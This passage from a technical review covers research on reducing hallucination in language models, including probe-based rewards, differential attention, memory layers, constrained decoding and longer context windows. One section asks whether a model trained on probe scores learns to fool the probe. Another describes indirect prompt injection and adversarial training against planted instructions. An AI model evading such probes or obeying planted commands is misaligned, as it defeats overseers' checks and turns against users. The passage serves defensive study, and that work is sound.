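*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) tested DoLa, inference-time intervention and similar methods on questions that come with a supporting text, and found that better factual recall can make a model less faithful to that text. This is a serious drawback for systems with retrieval. If a retrieved page names a country's new leader, a method that strengthens stored facts may cause the model to name the old one.

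Models have also improved since 2023. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared 15 methods on five models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The largest gains came from prompts that made the model deliberate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 12.0 points on 200 TruthfulQA questions and 5.6 points on TriviaQA, and having the model criticise its own answer added 3.1 points on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. Eleven of the methods ran on only 100 to 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Still, developers have little reason to change how a model computes its answers if they can get a larger gain from a prompt.

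### Probe scores as a training reward

A developer can also use a probe during training. Rewards based on checked claims reduce hallucination, but checking each claim with a search engine and a large model is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on an expanded set of the long-answer prompts that Obeso and colleagues had developed. Their method has five steps:

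1. Gemma writes long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the factual claims and checks them with web searches.
2. The team uses Gemini's labels to train two monitoring probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the chance that the claim is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct it.
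4. Two reward probes, trained on Gemini's grades of earlier attempts, score the reply. One handles retractions and the other corrections. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for clarity and relevance, which the original Gemma gives.
5. Reinforcement learning trains Gemma on this reward, for 360 steps in the main run.

The monitoring probes keep running after training. When they flag a claim, the trained model writes 32 possible responses. A program decides by majority vote whether to retract or correct the claim. It then uses the reward probes to select the best response and inserts it into the answer before the model continues.

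The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from the retractions and corrections. The remaining 35 came from their effect on the rest of the answer, because a model makes fewer false claims after reading a correction of its own text.

Training accounted for only part of this improvement. Without reinforcement learning, the original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it used the monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. The trained model without the probes achieved only 10%. A company that released just the new weights would lose most of the benefit.

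The probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were true. The model corrected 22% of the false claims they caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%, so it successfully handled about a third of all its false claims.

The main advantage of using probes is their lower cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search for the same rewards would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The probes still depend on Gemini for their labels, but those labels can be reused throughout training.

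### Whether the model learns to fool the probe

A model trained on a probe's score might learn to raise the score without becoming more truthful. It could change its activations so that the probe no longer detects false claims, or find wording that the probe wrongly scores as a good correction.

Prasad and colleagues blocked the first route by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the trained model's text, so changes to the trained model's own activations can't affect the reward. After training, the team ran the same probes on the trained model's activations. The probes selected successful corrections about as well as before, so training had not noticeably damaged the signal. The monitoring probes were never part of the reward, so training did not directly reward the model for evading them.

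The second route remains possible because the model can still change its wording. To test for this, the team had Gemini grade the results using web search instead of the probes. The share of successful corrections and retractions rose during training by this measure too. In a separate test on the original Gemma, the team used the reward probes to choose from increasing numbers of responses, up to 256 per flagged claim. Gemini's grades kept improving as the number grew, whereas easily fooled probes should eventually have favoured misleading responses. At 256 responses, the probes' choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

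Gemini judged the final evaluation with the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels, so it is not a fully independent judge. If it consistently labeled a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes could learn that error and the evaluation would not catch it. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not lower its error count by saying less. With corrections inserted into the text, the number fell to 59.1, a drop of 7% that is too small to explain a 58% reduction in hallucinations. Scores on nine of ten standard tests stayed within about one point of the original model's, while MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In 1,000 blind comparisons of answers without inserted corrections, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Training therefore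 made no noticeable difference to the judged quality of the answers, even though false claims fell by 10% and accuracy was one of the criteria.

These checks cover one model and a short training run. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they accept that longer training could reverse this. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections also caused the rest of an answer to break down.

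## Changes to attention and memory inside the transformer

Probes and steering vectors leave the network's design unchanged. Researchers have also redesigned its layers, either to help attention find the relevant part of a long text or to let the model store more facts. Differential attention reduced unsupported statements in one small set of tests, and adding memory raises factual accuracy. The main experiments on both methods did not measure whether a model abstains more often when it lacks an answer.

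### Subtracting one attention map from another

Attention weights each token so far by how well its key matches the current token's query, then sums the value vectors using those weights. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so the many irrelevant tokens in a long document can together receive more weight than the one relevant sentence.

*Differential Transformer* (2024), which Ye, Dong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, calls this excess "attention noise". Its remedy is to compute the shares twice and subtract:

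output = (softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ · softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)) · V

- Q₁ and Q₂ are two sets of queries, and K₁ and K₂ are two sets of keys. Each softmax produces an attention map, the shares that each token gives to the tokens so far.
- d is the length of each query and key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with that length.
- V contains the value vectors.
- λ sets how much of the second map to subtract. The model learns it during training, starting from 0.2 in the first layer and about 0.8 in the last.

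Suppose the first map puts 0.40 on the relevant passage and 0.60 on everything else, and the second map puts 0.15 on the passage and 0.85 on everything else. With λ at 0.6, the relevant passage is left with 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.31, and the rest with 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.09. The relevant passage's share of the total rises from 40% to about 78%. The total shrinks to 0.40, and a normalisation step then rescales the output.

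If the two maps were identical, the subtraction would shrink every weight by the same proportion and the share would stay at 40%. The method works only if the maps match on the irrelevant tokens and differ on the relevant ones. Nobody labels the tokens as relevant or irrelevant, so the model has to learn this difference through ordinary next-token training. Ye and colleagues compare the idea to noise-cancelling headphones.

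"Differential Transformer" halved the number of attention heads to keep its model the same size as an ordinary transformer. The differential model processed 5% to 12% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary one. In one test, six sentences, each assigning a number to a city, were hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens, and the models were asked for two of the numbers. The ordinary transformer was right 55% of the time and the differential one 85%.

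### The hallucination tests

For the hallucination tests, Ye and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. One used differential attention. The other, the baseline, was a standard transformer with the same refinements as Meta's LLaMA. GPT-4o judged whether each output was accurate and free of hallucinations, using a reference answer. The table shows the share that passed, out of 100 examples per dataset.

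| Task | Dataset | Standard transformer | Differential transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | XSum | 44% | 53% |
| | CNN/DM | 32% | 41% |
| | MultiNews | 42% | 61% |
| Question answering | Qasper | 28% | 39% |
| | HotpotQA | 36% | 46% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 29% | 36% |

The average rose from 35% to 46%, so the differential model still failed more than half the time. With 100 examples per dataset, only the gain on MultiNews is clearly larger than chance would produce. But all six results improved, and an average gain of 11 points over 600 examples is unlikely to be luck.

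The supplied text contained the correct facts in every example, so the tests measure whether a model uses a document properly. They don't measure how well it recalls facts from memory or whether it abstains when it should. This kind of attention might help a system with web search, since models with search often cite a real page that does not support the claim, but nobody has shown that a 3-billion-parameter model's gains carry over to such a system.

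Ye and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from better focus on the essential information. Poor focus may be only part of the problem, however, because concentrated attention doesn't help if it is on the wrong words. In machine translation, *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that attention was more concentrated in hallucinated translations than in correct ones (0.296 against 0.249 on its measure). It also moved less from one word to the next, because it stayed on a few irrelevant words in the source.

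### Negative attention

For *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained their own differential model to study how it works, because the original weights were not public. The model's two attention maps were similar overall but differed more on the tokens with the highest attention, as the noise-cancelling account predicts. But in most layers, the final attention had fewer scores near zero than ordinary attention, so the model was not simply filtering out irrelevant text.

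Many tokens received negative scores instead. If the first map gives a misleading sentence 0.05 and the second gives it 0.20, then with a λ of 0.6 its score is 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.20 = −0.07, and the layer subtracts that sentence's content. Ordinary attention cannot do this because its weights are never negative. In a test where the model must name the person who receives something, the differential model gave less weight to the giver, a plausible wrong answer.

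### Adding the idea to a finished model

Differential attention normally requires pretraining from scratch. Kong and colleagues therefore designed DEX, which adds a similar subtraction to an existing model. It leaves the attention formula alone and changes each selected head's output O:

O′ = O − λ · f(O)

Here f is a small learned transformation. In each layer, DEX applies f to the half of the heads whose attention is most spread out. It raises λ gradually from zero to avoid disrupting what the model has already learned. Training updates f, λ and some of the attention weights, using 887 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

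The team applied DEX to five Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, DEX raised the average score on 11 language tests from 60.2 to 64.2, while the best alternative method trained on the same text reached 61.9. However, this lead came from a single test, WSC, in which the model must identify what a pronoun refers to. DEX raised the WSC score from 37.5 to 63.5. On the other ten tests, DEX averaged 64.3 and LoRA, a standard method that trains small sets of added weights, averaged 64.4. The pattern was the same in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where DEX averaged 70.2 without WSC and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 70.4.

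DEX also raised Llama 3B's accuracy at finding one of eight hidden sentences from 66.9% to 78.3%. The baseline was the unmodified model, so the additional training may account for some of the gain. The main experiments did not test for hallucination.

### The second version

The original design had practical problems at scale. It read the stored value vectors twice for each new token, which could slow text generation, and it needed custom software. Its normalisation step could also destabilise training. When a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens, the output can shrink by a factor of about 90 (the square root of 8,192), and the normalisation scales it back up by the same factor.

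*Differential Transformer V2* (2026), a blog post by four members of the original team, removes that normalisation. It doubles the number of queries instead of halving the number of heads, and subtracts one head from the other in pairs that share keys and values. The model also computes a separate λ for each token and head. Decoding is about as fast as in a standard transformer.

After 1 trillion training tokens, the new version's pretraining loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than a standard transformer's, and training was more stable. Ye and colleagues were still running the experiments when they published the post, which reports no hallucination results. *Differential Mamba* (2025) applies the subtraction to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The original evidence on hallucination comes from one pair of 3-billion-parameter models.

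### Memory layers

Better attention helps a model use the text in front of it but adds no storage for facts. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, added storage by replacing the feed-forward network in some layers with a large lookup table. For each token, a memory layer takes these steps:

1. It turns the token's vector into a query.
2. It compares the query with a table of keys and selects the few with the largest dot products.
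3. A softmax turns those dot products into shares, and the layer mixes the matching values accordingly.

This closely resembles attention, except that the keys and values are weights learned in training rather than vectors computed from the user's text. Unlike a retrieval index, the table contains no documents that a user could check or a developer could replace.

Comparing each query with millions of keys would be slow, so the layer uses a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), which splits the query into two halves and compares each half with its own list of half-keys. Every pair of half-keys stands for one full key, whose score is the sum of the two halves' scores. Two lists of 4,096 half-keys cover about 16.8 million full keys with 8,192 comparisons. The search remains exact because any full key among the best k must be made of halves that are each among the best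 k in their own list.

The table shows results for models built on a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The first four models use almost the same amount of computation. The TriviaQA score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions accuracy | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
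| Standard transformer | 1.3 billion | 7.8% | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1% | 31.5 |
| Memory layers, 1 million values | 3.4 billion | 13.7% | 42.9 |
| Memory layers, 64 million values | 139 billion | 20.8% | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, with 10 times the compute | 7 billion | 25.1% | 64.0 |

With the largest table, the small model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. It needs less computation but more storage, since it has about 20 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B. The result fits the earlier finding that recall depends on all of a model's parameters, including those it rarely uses.

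The gains were smaller in a larger model. When Berges and colleagues added 64 billion memory parameters to an 8-billion-parameter transformer, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 27.1% on Natural Questions and from 59.7% to 63.0% on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. The TriviaQA score rose from 63.6 to 68.2. Scores rose by about two points on one coding test and fell by two on another.

These tests count right answers without distinguishing wrong answers from abstentions. If both 8-billion-parameter models answered every question in Natural Questions, the error rate fell only from 74.8% to 72.9%. Berges and colleagues mention "fewer hallucinations" only as a hope for future learning methods.

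### Engram

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University introduce a simpler lookup called Engram. Their starting point is that a transformer uses several layers just to recognise a familiar name. In an example from earlier work, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents the last word as a country in the first layers, then as a royal title, and identifies Diana only in the sixth layer. A table could store an entry for "Princess of Wales" and supply it at once.

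Engram looks up short runs of tokens, known as n-grams:

1. Software merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so that "Apple" and "apple" share an entry.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens at each position.
3. Hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed number, convert each run into row numbers in several tables. Different runs sometimes land on the same row, but they are unlikely to do so in every table.
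4. The rows together form a memory vector e. A gate then decides how much of it to add to the token's own vector.

The gate is

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

The vector h is the token's current activation, which already contains information from the earlier text, and W_K contains learned weights. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the vector's length, and σ is the logistic function. If the memory fits the context, α is close to 1 and most of the memory passes through; if the two conflict, α is close to 0. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gates tend to open for names that span several tokens and for fixed phrases.

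The row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so software can fetch the rows before the model uses them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's main memory instead of the graphics processor's, and processing slowed by less than 3%.

An experiment with Engram compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each, of which 3.8 billion were active for each token. One had 72 routed experts. The other had 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram. Both trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had a larger Engram table of 18.5 billion parameters.

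| Test | Experts only | Engram, same size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (people, places and works) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (maths problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Compared with a model of equal size without it, the Engram memory improved reasoning more than recall of facts. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to assemble names and phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. Activations in the Engram model's fifth layer most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the model without the memory.

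The gain on TriviaQA was also much smaller than the 11-point gain of Meta's memory layers over a mixture of experts. Meta's comparison model had only four experts per layer, which may have made it a weak baseline. Differences in the models' size and training data could also explain the gap.

The main comparison doesn't test hallucination or abstention, and the lookup cannot signal that a fact is missing. A hash function returns a row for every run of tokens, including an invented name. Meta's memory layers also always return their best matches, however poor. A gate may learn to suppress an irrelevant row, but the model must still learn to abstain when a fact is missing.

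### Released models with n-gram memory

Two Chinese developers have used this kind of memory in released models. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters plus 51 billion in n-gram tables. The Qwen team added the tables to increase capacity with little extra computation. As they enlarged the range of n-grams, the training loss kept falling but accuracy on other tests levelled off. The main result so far for the second version of differential attention is also a lower loss, which may therefore not bring better answers.

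*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model released in September with 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in Engram tables. DeepSeek added Engram "to strengthen model capabilities" and does not present it as a fix for hallucination. Before post-training, the model answered 42.3% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. The older V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 30.1%, and V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 55.2%.

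Size alone could explain this result. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of parameters, extrapolating from the two older models gives about 40% for a model with 552 billion parameters and 44% for one with 748 billion, the total including Engram. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and DeepSeek also changed the training data. The comparison does not include V4.1-Flash without Engram, so it cannot show what the tables contributed.

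No released frontier model is publicly known to use differential attention or added memory specifically to reduce hallucination. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their architectures, so they could be using similar designs without saying so.

### Whether a new architecture is a targeted fix

An addition can raise general ability and still be a targeted fix if its developers made it to reduce a particular failure. Differential attention partly meets this definition. Its inventors designed it to stop models from attending to irrelevant text, which is one plausible cause of hallucination. But they also present it as a better general design, and in the post on the second version, Ye and colleagues argue that it would be worth using for stability or efficiency even if the loss did not improve. Memory layers and Engram are closer to a more efficient form of scaling, since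 they add parameters with little extra computation.

Some of the differential transformer's advantage in the hallucination tests may come from being a better language model overall, rather than from a specific effect on hallucination. It matched the loss of a standard transformer with about 64% of the training tokens (160 billion against 251 billion). Ye and colleagues compared models trained on the same amount of text, but comparing models with equal loss would be a fairer test.

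Cheng and colleagues compared models with and without Engram at equal loss. They stopped the Engram model's pretraining early, when its loss matched that of the finished model without Engram, and then trained both in the same way on long texts. The Engram model found several hidden items in a long text 97.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the other, and scored 37.5% against 34.5% on questions about long texts. Engram's benefit for finding information therefore goes beyond its general improvement in predicting text. A similar experiment with differential attention would show how much it reduces hallucination beyond any general improvement in predicting text.

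For questions without supplied documents, better recall reduces errors only modestly if the model remains just as likely to guess when it cannot recall the answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 80% of the questions it does not get right. Raising its accuracy from 48.8% to 50.7%, as Engram did on TriviaQA, would lower its error rate from 41.0% to 39.4%. TruthRL's abstention training cut Llama's error rate by more than half while lowering its accuracy by about one point.

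A developer who only wants to reduce hallucinations has little reason to start by changing the architecture, because pretraining a model with a new design costs far more than teaching an existing one to abstain. The expense is easier to justify when the new design also improves reasoning, recall and efficiency.

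## Fixes for malformed output, long inputs and planted instructions

Every fix described so far leaves much hallucination in place, but targeted fixes have worked better against some other failures. A rule applied during decoding can guarantee the format of a model's output. Modest extra training lets a model accept texts many times longer than before, and training against simulated attacks has taught models to ignore most commands that outsiders plant in documents. How completely each fix works depends largely on whether a program can check the result.

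### Constrained decoding

Programs often use a model's output directly, for example as a database entry, and one missing quotation mark can make the output unreadable to them. Developers usually ask for JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data, and write a schema that lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold. A model that only sees the schema in its prompt will sometimes break it. Constrained decoding prevents this in four steps:

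1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into rules for what may come next at each point in the output.
2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to one, and draws the next token.

Suppose a schema requires a name and a date of birth, and the model has reached the day in Ada Lovelace's date of birth, 10 December 1815. It gives "11" a probability of 50%, "10" 45% and "10th" 5%. The software blocks "10th", so Z is 0.95, and the probabilities of "11" and "10" rise to 53% and 47%. The output may well be:

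`{"name": "Ada Lovelace", "born": "1815-12-11"}`

A model's output can follow the required format and still contain a wrong date. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, describes "wrong answer, valid schema" as the concerning case. A program can detect broken JSON and retry, but it will store a wrong date like any other.

A schema can cause a hallucination. If a field accepts only dates, the software enforcing the schema blocks "unknown", so a model that would have abstained has to give a date. Developers can avoid this by also allowing null, JSON's empty value.

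OpenAI added constrained decoding to its developer interface in August 2024. In the company's own test of complicated schemas, a 2023 version of GPT-4 followed them less than 40% of the time. Training a version of GPT-4o to understand schemas raised compliance to 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised it to 100%. An output can still be incomplete if it reaches the length limit.

### Whether the format harms the answer

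Several studies have found that models reason worse when they have to write in JSON, but the studies disagree about the cause. Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2025 that a strict format with no room for reasoning limits what a model can work out. In 2026 Reddy and colleagues blamed token masking for pushing the model towards text it would not normally write, while Lee and colleagues blamed the prompt.

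In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by comparing runs with and without masking, using the same prompt and format for both. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint required exactly four letters. In the two-step method, a model reasoned freely and then a larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the answer. The table shows accuracy.

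| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, constrained | Free reasoning, unconstrained answer | Free reasoning, constrained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1% | 62.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6% | 84.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

With the same reasoning, the constraint raised every model's score by about 3 to 6 points. Four of the six models scored much lower when reasoning inside JSON than with the two-step method, although the larger extracting model may account for part of that gap. For the last two models, the JSON scores had a standard deviation of 27 to 28 points across three wordings of the instructions, which supports the view that the prompt causes much of the drop in scores.

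Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't lower accuracy if the format permits the correct answer and the reasoning is the same with and without masking. If the unconstrained model would write the correct answer with probability P, the constrained model writes it with probability P divided by the product of the Z values at each step. No Z is greater than one, so the result is at least P. The proof doesn't cover a schema that makes a model cut its reasoning short. They also count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, which makes sense when a program reads the output but not when a person does.

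Rules based on knowledge of the answer, such as its length or type, helped more than punctuation rules, with gains of up to 17.4%. Constraining the reasoning was riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition maths by 6.6%. Developers can avoid most of these problems by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens in these experiments.

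### Making a model accept longer text

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that context windows grew from 512 tokens in the first transformer to 2 million in xAI's Grok 4.20, released in February 2026. Pretraining entirely on such long texts would be very expensive, so developers usually pretrain on shorter ones and extend the window afterwards.

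The main obstacle is how the model represents position. Most models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. At position m, it rotates pair i by the angle m · θ_i, where θ_i is a fixed speed. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens. Fast pairs encode the exact order of neighbouring words and slow pairs long distances.

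Suppose a slow pair needs 60,000 tokens for a full turn. In training on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, it turns at most about 49 degrees. In a text of 131,072 tokens, it would make more than two full turns, producing angles that never occurred in training. Position interpolation, a method from 2023, divides every position by the extension factor s, which is 16 here, so all angles stay within the trained range. But this also puts neighbouring words 16 times closer together, which makes their order harder to distinguish.

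YaRN, which Peng and colleagues introduced the same year, slows down only the pairs that need it:

θ_i′ = γ_i · θ_i + (1 − γ_i) · θ_i / s

The value γ_i is 1 for pairs that turn many times within the original length, which keep their speed, and 0 for pairs that never complete a turn, which slow down by the full factor. The rest fall in between. YaRN also sharpens the attention scores, because a softmax over more tokens spreads attention more thinly, and it adds no parameters. According to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), YaRN needed a tenth of the training tokens of earlier methods and 2.5 times fewer training steps, and reached windows of 128,000 tokens.

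Both the rescaling and the further training matter. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending a model from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens in a separate stage after the main pretraining. A comparison run that trained on longer text without changing the rotation speeds collapsed past 32,000 tokens. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on one set of tests at lengths beyond the training texts, the average score was 24.4 with rescaling alone and 59.3 after further training. The paper's own variant of YaRN raised it to 72.7.

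Other successors try to reduce YaRN's side effects, such as making a model slightly worse at its ordinary work on short texts. On texts of 4,000 tokens, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 6.02 with YaRN and 5.72 with the method in *MrRoPE* (2026). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better).

### Using the text well

A model that accepts a million tokens may still fail to use most of them. Rescaling lets a model read distant positions but does not directly correct position bias, the tendency to use information from some parts of a text better than from others.

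Tests from 2026 show that models accept much longer inputs than they can use well. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which gives agents tasks in environments of increasing size, most models exceeded 70% accuracy at 8,000 tokens, a small fraction of their windows, but accuracy fell quickly as the environments grew. From about 32,000 tokens, the gap between the leading commercial models and the open ones widened, until the commercial models were two to three times as accurate. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well at first, but all of them did much worse as the tasks became harder, so length is only part of the difficulty.

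The best models are now much better at finding a particular passage. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports results on a test in which the model must find the reply to one of eight similar requests scattered through a long conversation. Astra scored 100.0% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. LOCA-bench and PredicateLongBench both predate Astra, and its scores on this test don't show whether it has closed the gap on tasks that require combining many parts of a text.

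Longer windows still help modestly in practice. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though it could save notes in files with either window.

### Training against planted instructions

When an assistant reads emails or web pages, the text may contain commands that a stranger has planted for the model. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The user's request and the stranger's text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model has to learn which parts to obey. *SecPO* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the developer marks which parts are trusted, then fine-tunes the model on simulated attacks until it follows only the trusted prompt and treats the rest as data.

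OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own system message first, then the application's developer, the user, and finally the output of tools such as a search engine. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) turns this ranking into an exact rule. The rule starts with all possible replies and goes through the sources in order, keeping only the replies that also satisfy each source's instructions. It skips any instruction that would leave no replies. For example, a model can write JSON for the developer and French for the user, but if a web page then tells it to write plain English prose, it should ignore that instruction.

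The training tasks are deliberately easy, such as including a certain word in the reply, so that a failure means the model obeyed the wrong source, not that it lacked the skill. An attacking model writes a conflicting lower-ranked message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained and revises it. A short Python program checks each reply, and reinforcement learning rewards those that pass. Guo and colleagues left out tasks that would need a language model as judge, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

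This training raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, including on kinds of task it had not trained on. The team also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them adapt their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when a second check screened the replies. Science and maths scores stayed about the same, but the model's win rate against the older o1 in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%.

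A model can also resist attacks by refusing anything suspicious, much as abstention training can produce a model that declines every question. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

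OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger version of the approach. An attacking model and a varied group of defending models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so a defender gains little by doing nothing. OpenAI used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6 and found that this did not affect the model's normal capabilities.

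### How well GPT-6 Astra resists

OpenAI continued this training with Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one internal and one external test of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, supplied the external test.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | Average share of attempts the model resists | 96.23% | 99.79% |
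| Gray Swan | Estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | 27.0% | 8.5% |

On the internal test, the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about three. Repeated attempts explain part of the difference between 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5%, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the difference is probably due to the attacks used. The internal test uses attacks from the GPT-Red programme, which also shaped Astra's training, whereas Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. Gray Swan's figure is therefore a better guide to how Astra would fare against an unfamiliar attacker.

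These defenses may not hold up against new attacks. *TRACER* (2026) found that resistance trained on one way of presenting outside text carried over poorly to another. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against their finished defender, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily. Later training can also undo progress on related problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's November models, reports that the company's own highlights include a decline in resistance to jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests.

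### What a program can check

Software can detect a format error at the token that causes it and block that token, whatever the input. A program can often tell whether a model obeyed a planted instruction, but only after seeing the whole reply or action. Training can use that check to reward good behaviour, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will resist the next attack. Guo and colleagues suspect that training attacker and defender models against each other at a larger scale may require rewards that a program can compute, because otherwise both models could drift away from the real goal.

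The truth of a claim is usually harder to check than either. To block "11" in Ada Lovelace's date of birth, the software would already need the correct date, which would make the model's answer unnecessary. Rewards based on checking claims depend on search results and a judging model, and both can be wrong. Astra makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but no rule at the decoding step can guarantee that a sentence is true.

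Programs can still prevent or detect some hallucinations. If a system has retrieved ten documents, constrained decoding can limit its citations to those ten, which rules out invented sources. A program can also require every quotation to match its source exactly. The most common citation error that Fan and colleagues found in models with web search was citing a real source that does not support the claim. These checks would not stop that error, because detecting it requires judging what the source means.

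## Hallucination rates of commercial models from 2025 to 2026

Most experiments on targeted fixes used small open models and compared each model with and without a single change. Developers of commercial models change many things at once and usually publish scores only for the finished system. Those scores have improved a lot since early 2025, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. On one independent test, OpenAI's newest flagship guesses more often than the model it replaced.

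### The rise with o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. It reported their results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about publicly known facts about people, in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that OpenAI's two figures are both shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
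|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (the previous model) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

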